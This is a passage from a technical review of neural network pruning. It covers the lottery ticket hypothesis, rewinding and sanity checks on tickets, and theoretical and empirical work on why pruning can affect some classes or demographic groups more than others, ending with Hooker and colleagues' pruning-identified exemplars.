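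Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, explain the mask geometrically. They treat a network as a point whose coordinates are its weights. A trained network lies within a region of networks that have about the same test error. A mask fixes some coordinates at zero, which confines training to a smaller space. On this account, a round of IMP succeeds if the smaller space still passes through the region.

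Paul and colleagues' main evidence is that, at higher sparsities, the solutions from successive rounds were linearly mode connected when both matched the dense network's accuracy, and were not connected when IMP failed. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, rewinding to step 5,000 worked, while rewinding to step 0 or step 1,250 produced neither matching accuracy nor connected solutions. They also moved the rewound weights in a random direction, by the same distance as pruning moves them, and training still reached a connected solution in the cases where IMP worked. This explains how a mask chosen at the end of training can be useful near the beginning.

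The same geometry suggests why one large cut works worse than several small ones. Suppose that pruning moves a network with D remaining weights a distance R from its solution. Let rᵢ be the half-width of the good region in direction i, which is large where the error surface is flat. For a random cut, the share f of weights that can go while the smaller space still meets the region is roughly

f < (1/D) × Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

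The limit is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, if every half-width is half of R, and about 6% if every half-width is a quarter of R. A larger cut also increases R, and the region gets narrower as the network gets sparser. The formula predicted fairly well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than predicted because small weights tend to lie in flatter directions. By adjusting the size of each cut, Paul and colleagues reached the same sparsity on CIFAR-100 in seven rounds instead of eleven.

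After a round of pruning, full retraining produces new small weights that the next round can safely remove. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate produces fewer of them, so the next round does more damage.

Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) dispute part of this account in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*. They measured training loss instead of test error and found barriers between successive solutions. Without a barrier, they argue, training would have gone straight to the sparser solution. The two findings are compatible because loss also depends on the network's confidence and can rise while its answers stay the same. Saleem and colleagues still place all the IMP solutions in one connected low-loss region, with the reinitialised network outside it. Their experiments cover only ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while Paul and colleagues used three networks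 and three datasets.

Neither study measured groups separately, so a flat average along the line could hide a loss in one of them.

### Shuffled masks and random tickets

If a mask records what the dense network learned, corrupting that information should lower the ticket's accuracy. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested this in two ways. They chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the subnetworks on the real data. They also shuffled the masks within each layer, preserving only the number of weights kept per layer. Neither change lowered the accuracy of subnetworks reset to their initial weights.

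Su and colleagues then built "random tickets" without any training. They used a simple formula to set the share of weights to keep in each layer, with smaller shares in later layers, and chose those weights at random. The table compares their results for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the dense network reached 94.6% accuracy. Learning rate rewinding, which Renda, Frankle and Carbin proposed in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020), keeps the trained weights and repeats only the learning rate schedule.

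| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to initial weights | 92.6% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Random ticket | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Learning rate rewinding | 94.1% | 93.0% | 90.8% |

Learning rate rewinding depended on what the network had learned. At 90% sparsity, shuffling the surviving weights within each layer lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.4%, and choosing the mask with only half the data lowered it to 93.0%.

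These results are less damaging to the lottery ticket hypothesis than they look. Su and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and mostly one-shot pruning, and resetting to the initial weights was already known to fail on such networks at that rate. Their random tickets therefore matched subnetworks that were not winning tickets. The experiments do show that a fair random control must keep a sensible number of weights in each layer, since a poor allocation can severely reduce accuracy. At 98% sparsity, VGG-19 reached 10% accuracy with ordinary lottery ticket pruning, no better than guessing, and 92.5% with a random ticket.

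Tickets found by later methods have passed similar checks. Arora and Teuscher shuffled the masks that their search method found for ResNet-20, and networks with the original masks were consistently more accurate than those with shuffled masks, especially at high sparsity.

### A stricter definition

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, objected that many tickets had matched only badly trained dense networks. With a learning rate of 0.005 and about 78 epochs of training, a dense ResNet-20 reached 88.0% accuracy and its ticket 87.1%. With 160 epochs, the dense network improved to 89.6% but the ticket only to 87.4%, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points.

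Ma and colleagues' stricter definition compares the ticket with a dense network trained for long enough at a good learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the ticket must come within half a point of that network's accuracy. It must also beat a network with the same mask and new random weights by more than half a point, whatever learning rate that network is trained at, and clearly beat a small dense network with the same number of weights. They call a subnetwork that meets these conditions a "jackpot" ticket. One that matches only a dense network trained at the same, worse learning rate is a "secondary prize" ticket.

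Ma and colleagues found no clear jackpot tickets, though one small network, MobileNet-v1, came close at 83.2% sparsity. Secondary prize tickets were common on small datasets, but none clearly appeared on ImageNet or on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes. Their definition of a ticket excluded rewound subnetworks, so the negative result applies only to tickets that start from the original initial weights. Rewinding consistently raised accuracy in their experiments.

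Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation*, offer a reason that low learning rates help. At a rate of 0.01, the largest initial weights in ResNet-20 tended to remain among the largest after training, so the ticket started partway to a good solution. At 0.1, the overlap between the largest weights before and after training was close to chance. The large batches in Maene and colleagues' experiments may have helped partly for the same reason, because training for the same number of epochs took fewer steps, which kept all the solutions somewhat closer to their starting weights.

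### What engineers use instead of IMP

The main practical alternative is to prune a trained network and continue training from its trained weights. Renda and colleagues found that retraining a pruned network with ordinary fine-tuning, at a small fixed learning rate, did worse than both weight rewinding and learning rate rewinding.

Liu and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they report that "pruning & fine-tuning" beats both lottery tickets and rewound subnetworks. But their fine-tuning repeats the full 150-epoch schedule, starting at the high learning rate, so it closely resembles learning rate rewinding. With this method, pruned ResNet-20 networks were more accurate than the dense network up to about 70% sparsity. The methods had equal training time, since each needs the trained dense network to choose the mask and then trains the subnetwork for the same number of epochs.

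Maene and colleagues likewise see no clear advantage in resetting over ordinary iterative pruning. Gradual pruning takes less computation because it removes weights during a single training run. For large language models, even one full retraining can take too much computation, so engineers often prune in one shot with little or no retraining.

### Transformers and language models

According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), researchers extended lottery ticket results to large networks, including the transformers behind most large language models, by rewinding the weights to an early training step. In the stricter terminology, the subnetworks found this way are matching subnetworks. Maene and colleagues cite one apparent exception, a 2020 study that found tickets in the language model BERT without rewinding. But BERT had been pretrained on a large body of text, so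 its starting weights were not random.

Newer work mostly tries to avoid IMP. *TwIST* (2025) treats the repeated search for a ticket as the main obstacle in transformers, and proposes training the dense network so that most randomly chosen subnetworks work well without retraining. If this succeeds, the subnetworks perform well because of how the dense network was trained rather than because of lucky initial weights.

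Separate theoretical work studies the "strong" lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends this work to attention, the part of a transformer that relates the words of a text to one another. Such proofs show that these subnetworks exist, but not that IMP can find them.

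As late as 2026, Tscheschner and colleagues noted that pruning alone does not reliably find tickets in large networks. The original hypothesis thus has good support for small networks and for some carefully chosen training settings, but for larger networks the evidence generally supports only the version with rewinding. It remains hard to test whether a language model with billions of weights contains winning tickets at its random initialisation, because every round of IMP would repeat the pretraining.

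### Which pruned networks are winning tickets

Studies of unequal accuracy loss use several kinds of pruned network, and most of these are not winning tickets.

| Procedure | Weights when retraining starts | Can it produce a winning ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| IMP with a reset to step 0 | Original initial values | Yes, if accuracy and training time match |
| IMP with rewinding | Values from early in training | No, but it can produce a matching subnetwork |
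| Learning rate rewinding | Trained values | No |
| Pruning with fine-tuning | Trained values | No |
| Gradual pruning | No restart, since pruning happens during training | No |
| One-shot pruning without retraining | No retraining | No |

A finding about one kind of pruned network may not hold for another. Suppose a gradually pruned network loses most of its accuracy on a rare class. If this happens because too few weights remain, a winning ticket of the same size may have the same problem. But if it happens because the network had too little training left to recover after the last cuts, a ticket may avoid the problem, since it trains from the beginning with its mask already fixed. Tickets tend to return to the dense network's solution, which is a reason to expect some of the same mistakes. But similar weights do not guarantee the same accuracy on a small group, so only tests on the tickets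 themselves can show whether they have the problem.

Even those tests depend on which dense network the ticket is compared with. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the best ResNet-20 ticket with 8.6% of the weights reached 89.7% accuracy. The dense network that supplied its mask, trained at a learning rate of 0.01, reached 90.3%, but a dense network trained at 0.1 reached 92.4%. The ticket therefore lost 0.6 points relative to the first network and 2.7 relative to the second. A group's accuracy loss could likewise look small if the low learning rate had already made the dense network less accurate on that group.

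## Theoretical reasons to expect unequal loss

Several mathematical arguments suggest that pruning could harm some groups more than others, and one well-known argument suggests it could do the opposite. Only one of these arguments is about pruning itself. The others are about networks of different sizes or networks with a limited ability to memorize, so applying them to pruning requires a further inference.

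### A bound on each group's extra loss

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much pruning can raise the loss for a group. Let W be the dense network's trained weights and Δ the change that pruning makes to them. For each removed weight, Δ contains minus that weight's value, and everywhere else it contains zero. If J_a(W) is the average loss on group a, the group's extra loss is

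R(a) = J_a(W + Δ) − J_a(W).

There is no simple formula for J_a, but a second-order Taylor expansion approximates it near W using its slope and its curvature:

R(a) = g_a · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_a Δ + remainder.

The gradient g_a contains the rate at which the group's loss changes with each weight. The product g_a · Δ multiplies each rate by the change in its weight and adds up the results. The Hessian H_a is a table of second derivatives, which describe how these rates change as the weights change. The remainder is of order ‖Δ‖³, where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ, so it is negligible only if pruning moves the weights a short distance.

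Two standard inequalities turn this expansion into a bound. The product g_a · Δ cannot exceed the length of g_a times the length of Δ. The curvature term cannot exceed ½ λ_a ‖Δ‖², where λ_a is the largest eigenvalue of H_a, meaning the curvature in the direction where the group's loss bends upwards most sharply. Therefore

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ ‖Δ‖ + ½ λ_a ‖Δ‖² + remainder.

The length ‖g_a‖, called the gradient norm, measures how steep the group's loss is at the dense network's weights. A large norm means a small change to the weights could noticeably help or harm the group. The length ‖Δ‖ grows as pruning removes more weights. In the earlier example with ten weights, the first round removed 0.08 and 0.03, so ‖Δ‖ is √(0.08² + 0.03²), or about 0.085. Since ‖Δ‖ is the same for every group, any difference between the groups' bounds must come from the gradient norm, the curvature or the remainder.

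Tran and colleagues then connect both quantities to the dense network's mistakes. A group's gradient norm is at most the average, over its examples, of the prediction error times the sensitivity of the output to the weights. For a network with two classes, they also show that

λ_a ≤ average of [f(1 − f) × ‖∇s‖² + |f − y| × λ(∇²s)].

Here y is the true label, 0 or 1, and f is the probability that the network assigns to label 1. The terms ∇s and ∇²s are the slopes and curvatures of s, the raw score that the network converts into f. The paper writes f for both, but the formula holds for the raw score. The factor f(1 − f) is largest, at 0.25, when f is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 when f is 0.99. The bound is therefore higher for groups with many examples that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

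### Measurements on UTKFace

The paper's main experiments use UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify ethnicity, removed its smallest weights to reach several levels of sparsity, and averaged the results over ten runs. The group labelled White makes up 42% of the data, Black 19%, Asian and Indian 15% each, and Others 7%.

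In the dense network, the White group had high accuracy and a small gradient norm. Pruning barely changed its accuracy, which even rose at high sparsity. The Others group started with much lower accuracy and a larger gradient norm, and its accuracy fell steeply. Across the five groups, smaller groups tended to have larger gradient norms, and those with larger gradient norms tended to have larger Hessian eigenvalues. A VGG-19 network's accuracy also became more unequal across groups at high sparsity.

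Tran and colleagues also changed the size of a group directly, by training a ResNet-50 with each photograph of a man repeated up to 20 times. Without repetition, men had a larger gradient norm than women, but with enough copies they had a smaller one. This is better evidence that group size affects the gradient than a comparison of five groups that differ in many other ways.

These results are harder to interpret because the groups were usually also the classes. If heavy pruning makes a network answer "White" more often for every photograph, accuracy will rise on White faces and fall on the other groups. That is a real harm, but it could happen for reasons unrelated to gradient norms. "Others" is also a mixed category, so it may be hard to recognise as well as rare.

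In one experiment, Tran and colleagues used a small convolutional network to classify ethnicity and compared its accuracy across age groups, so the groups differed from the classes. Without any repair method, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity, 18.6 at 50%, 15.2 at 70% and 13.4 at 90%. Overall accuracy stayed between 53% and 56%. The gap was smaller at the two highest sparsity levels, which is the opposite of the pattern for ethnicity.

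### A majority and a minority

The argument about group size is easiest to see with two groups. Suppose that group A has 90% of the training data and group B has 10%. Training stops at a stationary point, where the average gradient is zero:

0.9 g_A + 0.1 g_B = 0, so g_B = −9 g_A.

The gradient for the minority group, B, is nine times as long as the gradient for the majority group, A, and points in the opposite direction. The two groups' effects on the weights balance because A has nine times as many examples.

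Suppose that ‖g_A‖ = 0.02, ‖g_B‖ = 0.18 and ‖Δ‖ = 0.5. If pruning moves the weights in the direction that is worst for B, then to first order B's loss rises by 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 and A's loss falls by 0.01. The average loss doesn't change, because 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0. As in the earlier arithmetic on accuracy, the average hides the harm to B.

But if pruning moves the weights in the opposite direction, the signs reverse, and B's loss falls by 0.09 while A's rises by 0.01. The equation shows that the minority's loss *changes* more, not that it increases. Tran and colleagues measure unfairness by the largest absolute difference in extra loss between groups, which is 0.10 in both cases, so their measure doesn't distinguish whether pruning helps or harms the minority.

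The argument needs another premise to predict harm to the minority. One possible premise is that the weights that mainly serve the minority stay small because few examples affect them, so magnitude pruning removes them first. This is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it. Another is that the curvature terms outweigh the gradient terms. If λ_A is 0.4 and λ_B is 2, the curvature terms can add up to 0.05 to A's loss and 0.25 to B's, whichever way the gradients point.

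### Gaps in the argument

With those numbers, the bounds are 0.06 for A and 0.34 for B, ignoring the remainder. These are only upper limits, so B could still lose less than A, with actual losses of, for example, 0.02 for B and 0.05 for A. A corollary in the paper, that heavier pruning leads to greater extra loss, also compares only the upper limits.

Tran and colleagues state the link between size and gradient norm for any two groups in a dataset, but their proof assumes that the dataset contains only those two. The link can fail with three groups. Suppose that the groups have 50%, 30% and 20% of the data and that their slopes along a single weight are −0.6, 1 and 0. The weighted average is zero, as it should be, but the smallest group has no gradient and the largest has a substantial one. For the five ethnic groups in UTKFace, the link is therefore an observation that does not follow from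 the theorem. The experiments also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training then stops where the average gradient balances the penalty, so the average gradient is not exactly zero even with two groups.

A further problem arises when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, as many image classifiers do. The error |f − y| is then close to zero for every training example, so both groups' gradients nearly vanish, even though the minority's may still be nine times as long. The bound on curvature also becomes small, because f(1 − f) is close to zero for confident predictions. On test data the errors and gradients can remain large, but the test groups' weighted gradients need not cancel out.

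Finally, the bound describes a network just after pruning, but most of the methods in the previous section then retrain the network. The expansion could also apply to a retrained network, but Δ would then include every change retraining made to the surviving weights, and sparsity would no longer determine its length. At high sparsity, Δ may also be too long for the approximation to hold. The theory is therefore most convincing for light, one-shot pruning without retraining and least informative about winning tickets.

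### Memorizing the long tail

Another argument is based on rare data and does not depend on slopes or curvature. In many image and text datasets, a few kinds of example are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, angles and settings. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, modelled each class as a mixture of such subpopulations and asked what a learner should do when a subpopulation appears only once in the training data.

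He defines how far a training method memorizes the label of an example as

P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it).

If networks classify an unusual bird correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 15% when it is not, its memorization score is 0.8. A typical bird scores close to zero because networks can learn its label from the other birds.

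Memorizing a single example can improve accuracy on the rest of its subpopulation. With n training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data will often appear just once in training, and more of its members will appear when the model is used. An extreme outlier also appears once but may never occur again. The learner cannot tell the two apart from one example, so the best strategy in Feldman's model is to memorize both. This includes examples that may be mislabelled, as long as the given label is still the most likely one.

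For correctly labelled data, the result is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman gives a numerical case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses among ten classes on those examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the error rate. The lowest achievable error is about 15%. If no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, the cost is negligible.

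Feldman then limits every memorization score to 0.5 and compares groups of different sizes and diversity:

| Subpopulations in group | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the groups in the first two rows share a dataset, the smaller one loses more than twice as much accuracy under the same limit. The groups in the first and third rows are the same size, but the more varied one loses about twice as much. In this model, a minority is therefore at risk if it has too few examples for how varied it is, so a small but uniform group could lose very little.

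The argument still needs to show that pruning limits memorization. Feldman proves that differentially private training, which restricts the influence of any single example, does so. He also lists model compression among the techniques that limit memorization, because fitting a label that the other data cannot predict usually takes more capacity. But he calls this explanation somewhat simplistic and proves nothing about how much memorization a network loses at a given sparsity. Frankle and Carbin's tickets fitted small datasets even at high sparsity, so the limit may not matter for such datasets until pruning is extreme.

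Feldman's theorem for realistic data also includes a factor for how strongly a model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation is connected to its predictions on the others. He argues that this connection should be strong for some simple classifiers and is likely to exist in deep networks. How pruning affects the connection is a separate question from how much the network can memorize.

### How much networks memorize

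Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. This avoided removing each example in turn and retraining, which would have taken millions of runs.

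About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. The highly memorized images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, so a network that no longer memorizes them loses some useful information and some label errors.

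In a more direct test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image clearly improved accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The pairs included 8.9% of CIFAR-100's test images and 2.9% of ImageNet's, and most of these test images appeared in only one pair.

When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, average accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the average loss. Some of the pairs are artefacts, because the strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicate photographs or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and those pairs mostly showed similar objects in unrelated pictures.

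These experiments removed training data without pruning the networks. Feldman and Zhang also found that a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 memorized largely the same CIFAR-100 images, so a moderately smaller network can still memorize the tail. In another test, they retrained only the final layer of a network whose earlier layers had learned from all the data. Only 38 training images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network, so most memorization seems to happen before the final layer. They write that compression is "likely" to affect memorization, but they did not test this.

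Later work extends and qualifies the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorized examples also help with new combinations of rare features. If so, forgetting them could hurt accuracy beyond their own subpopulations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorizing wrong labels can lower accuracy when such labels are common, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

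### Why a larger network might do worse on minorities

The opposing argument concerns spurious correlations, which are associations between a label and a feature that does not determine it. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the example of networks that learned to recognise pneumonia partly from metal tokens in X-rays, which differed between hospitals. Ordinary training minimises average loss, so it tends to favour such a feature if it is easy to learn and usually predicts the right label.

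In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how network size affects reliance on spurious correlations in two image datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The groups at risk of lower accuracy are blond men and waterbirds on land.

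Sagawa and colleagues trained with reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features given to a simple classifier. The best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fit all the training data. On both datasets, average error fell as model size increased.

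They explain this by the number of examples a network has to memorize. Their simulations have 3,000 examples, including a minority of 300 that contradict the spurious cue. A large network can follow the cue and memorize the 300 exceptions, or use the real feature and memorize every example that noise in this feature would make it get wrong. If there are 600 of those (an invented number), following the cue takes less memorization. Training tends towards the solution with less memorization, and the network then fails on new members of the minority. A small network cannot memorize the exceptions. Following the cue would leave it with a high loss on the upweighted minority, so it has to use the real feature.

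Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many noise features, which it can use only to memorize individual points. With enough of these features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, while without them it can be below one quarter. The proof assumes that minority groups make up at most one in 2,001 examples and that the cue is far less noisy than the real feature. Their simulations show the effect when minority groups make up 10% of examples. The effect disappears when the groups are the same size or the cue carries no information, and in those cases larger models do better on the worst group.

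Memorization has opposite consequences in the two theories because they differ on whether memorizing one example helps with similar ones. In Feldman's model, learning the label of one rare bird improves predictions on similar birds. In Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, the classifier memorizes a point through random noise unique to that point, which doesn't help it classify any other point. Real networks may memorize in both ways.

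The benefit to minorities that Sagawa and colleagues found in small networks does not show that pruning would help them too. Those networks were small from the beginning of training, whereas pruning starts with a dense network that may already rely on the cue, and it may keep the weights that detect it. The benefit also appeared in models too small to fit all their training data, and many pruned networks can still fit all of theirs.

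### Replies to the spurious-cue argument

Reweighting was an important condition. Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size with ordinary training. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined ordinary training more widely, varying the depth and width of image and language networks, and found that larger networks did not have higher worst-group error. Networks trained from random weights showed no clear change with size, but larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18.

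According to other replies, the large network may have learned the useful features after all. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, improved results on the worst group after training, either by retraining only the final layer or by changing the threshold for choosing a class. Larger networks could then do better both on average and on the worst group. This suggests that, at least in the settings they tested, the large network's earlier layers contain enough information to classify the minority, but the final classification step uses it poorly. Sagawa and colleagues found something similar when they discarded majority examples until the groups were equal in size. A large CelebA network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network.

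Group accuracy also depends on how the model is trained. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) finds that balancing the classes can greatly alter how worst-group accuracy changes with model size. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) shows that, in one large linear model, giving the minority more weight can improve its results but lower average accuracy. By contrast, in Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, reweighting has no effect once the classifier can fit every example.

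Error also doesn't have to rise or fall steadily with model size. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), the minority group's error can peak at different model sizes depending on the ratio of features to training examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious cue can lower the average test loss when the test data resemble the training data. An engineer who chooses a sparsity level by average accuracy could therefore keep a network that depends on the cue.

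### Where the predictions differ

The theories are about different quantities, so more than one could be true of the same network. But their predictions differ on which groups pruning affects and when.

| Theory | Examples most affected | Expected effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and curvature | Groups with a steep or sharply curved loss in the dense network | Possible large loss straight after pruning |
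| Memorization | Rare subpopulations with few training examples | Loss once the network can no longer memorize them |
| Spurious cue | Groups that contradict a common cue | Possible gain under reweighting, if the network becomes too small to memorize exceptions |

Retraining should help distinguish the first two explanations. If steep gradients cause the damage, retraining could repair much of it, provided the network still has enough capacity. If the network has too little capacity to memorize rare examples, retraining at the same sparsity should not restore accuracy on all of them, and accuracy on rare *training* examples should fall too. If a group loses test accuracy while the network still fits all of that group's training examples, the loss would need another explanation, such as a weaker connection between those examples and similar ones in the test set.

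When classes are the same size, as in CIFAR-10, the group-size argument gives no reason for one class to lose more accuracy than another, although classes can still differ in gradient norm and curvature. For such datasets, the memorization theory predicts losses on unusual images in every class, and larger losses in more varied classes. The spurious-cue theory predicts no benefit from pruning unless the images also contain a misleading cue that separates a majority from a minority.

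The predictions conflict most for groups such as waterbirds on land. Suppose an engineer trains a network with reweighting and prunes it until it can no longer fit all its training images. If the dense network had memorized those birds in a way that helped it recognise similar ones, test accuracy on this group should fall. If it had memorized them only as exceptions to the background cue, accuracy on the group could rise while average accuracy falls, provided that retraining makes the smaller network classify by the bird instead of the background. Sagawa and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that gain under ordinary training, because worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size.

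## Comparisons of many dense and pruned image classifiers

Two networks trained on the same data from different random weights will disagree on some test images even if neither is pruned. Comparing one dense network with one pruned network therefore cannot separate the effect of pruning from chance. In their 2019 study, Hooker and colleagues instead trained 30 networks for each dataset and level of sparsity, each from new random weights, and compared the sets of 30.

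### The test for classes

The study used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and a ResNet-18 on CelebA's blond-hair task. It pruned them with gradual magnitude pruning and did not reset the weights to earlier values, so none of the pruned networks is a winning ticket.

To find out whether pruning changed a class more than the average, Hooker and colleagues took each network's accuracy on that class and subtracted its overall accuracy. This removes any general decline. They then compared the 30 dense and 30 pruned results with Welch's t-test:

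t = (d₀ − dₚ) / √(s₀²/30 + sₚ²/30).

Here d₀ and dₚ are the average differences for the dense and pruned networks, and s₀ and sₚ are the standard deviations, which measure how much the difference varies between networks. In the study, a class counted as disproportionately affected if p was 0.05 or less, meaning chance alone would produce a t at least this large no more than 5% of the time.

In an invented example, accuracy on wolves averages 5 points above overall accuracy in the dense networks and 2 points above it in the pruned ones, with a standard deviation of 4 points in both. Then t = 3 / √(16/30 + 16/30), or 2.9, which exceeds the threshold of about 2, so the change for wolves is statistically significant. If the difference had shrunk by only 2 points, t would be 1.9 and the change would not be significant.

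The test detects changes in both directions, so a flagged class has not necessarily lost accuracy. ImageNet's test set has 50 images of each class, which makes overall accuracy the simple average of the class accuracies. If some classes fall behind the average, others must move ahead of it. Hooker and colleagues report that the average loss was far larger than the average gain. This suggests that a few classes fell well behind while a larger number gained a little.

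The test also treats some proportional losses as disproportionate. The study's null hypothesis is that the ratio of class accuracy to overall accuracy stays the same, but the test uses the difference between them. At 90% sparsity, overall ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.68% to 72.60%, or by about 5% of its value. A class that started at 40% and lost the same share would fall by only 2.1 points. Its ratio would not change, but the test would count this as a relative gain of two points.

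Finally, all the networks classify the same 50 images per class. Thirty retrainings can show that a change in a class's accuracy did not come from the randomness of training, but they can't show that it would hold for new images of that class. One more image that the pruned networks reliably get wrong can be enough to flag a class whose accuracy varies little between runs.

### Pruning identified exemplars

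Hooker and colleagues also compared predictions on individual images. For each image, they found the most common prediction among the 30 dense networks and among the 30 pruned ones. If the two differ, the image is a pruning identified exemplar (PIE).

The invented example below uses five networks of each kind.

| Image | Dense networks | Pruned networks | PIE? | Taxicab distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
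| A | 5 cat | 4 cat, 1 dog | No | 2 |
| B | 3 cat, 2 dog | 2 cat, 3 dog | Yes | 2 |
| C | 5 cat | 5 dog | Yes | 10 |
| D | 5 cat | 3 cat, 2 dog | No | 4 |

Image B is a PIE even though only one vote changed, while image D is not a PIE even though two did. The definition does not use the correct label, so a PIE can also be an image that the pruned networks get right and the dense ones get wrong.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) renamed these images compression identified exemplars, to cover quantization as well, and added the taxicab distance shown in the last column. For each label, this measure takes the difference between the number of dense networks and the number of pruned networks that chose it, then adds up the differences. For image C it is |5 − 0| + |0 − 5| = 10. The distance distinguishes C from B and ranks every image, so an auditor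 can inspect the few per cent that changed most. The auditor doesn't need to know the age or gender of the people in the photographs, which companies often don't have on record.

### ImageNet results and the role of chance

The last two columns of this table are not in the study. The first subtracts the number of classes that would be flagged by chance, and the second subtracts the number of PIEs found with the mildest form of quantization.

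| Compression | Accuracy | Classes flagged | PIEs | Flagged classes above 50 | PIEs above float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 | 18 | −200 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 | 120 | 174 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 | 322 | 1,054 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 | 587 | 3,117 |
| Quantization, float16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 | 8 | 0 |
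| Quantization, dynamic range int8 | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 | 94 | 174 |
| Quantization, fixed-point int8 | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 | 69 | 74 |

Testing 1,000 classes at p = 0.05 should flag about 50 of them even if pruning affects every class equally, and the study did not correct for this. If the classes were independent, the number of false positives would have a standard deviation of about 7, so the 58 classes flagged under float16 are consistent with chance and the 68 at 30% sparsity are only slightly above it. The real spread is probably wider, because accuracy on easily confused classes tends to move together, but this could not explain counts of 372 or 637. At 90% sparsity, pruning clearly changed the relative accuracy of more than half of ImageNet's classes.

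The evidence from CIFAR-10 is much weaker. The test flagged one class of ten at 30% and at 50% sparsity, none at 70% and two at 90%. Ten independent tests would flag at least one class by chance about 40% of the time and at least two about 9%. Hooker and colleagues suggest that the pruned networks still had enough weights for such a simple task.

The PIE counts need a similar correction. Storing weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers hardly changes what a network computes, and accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, yet the float16 networks produced 2,019 PIEs, more than networks with 30% of their weights pruned. The study trained a separate set of networks for each compression method, and any two sets of 30 networks would probably disagree on about 2,000 of the 50,000 test images even without compression. Comparing two sets of dense networks would have measured this disagreement directly,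 but the study does not report such a comparison.

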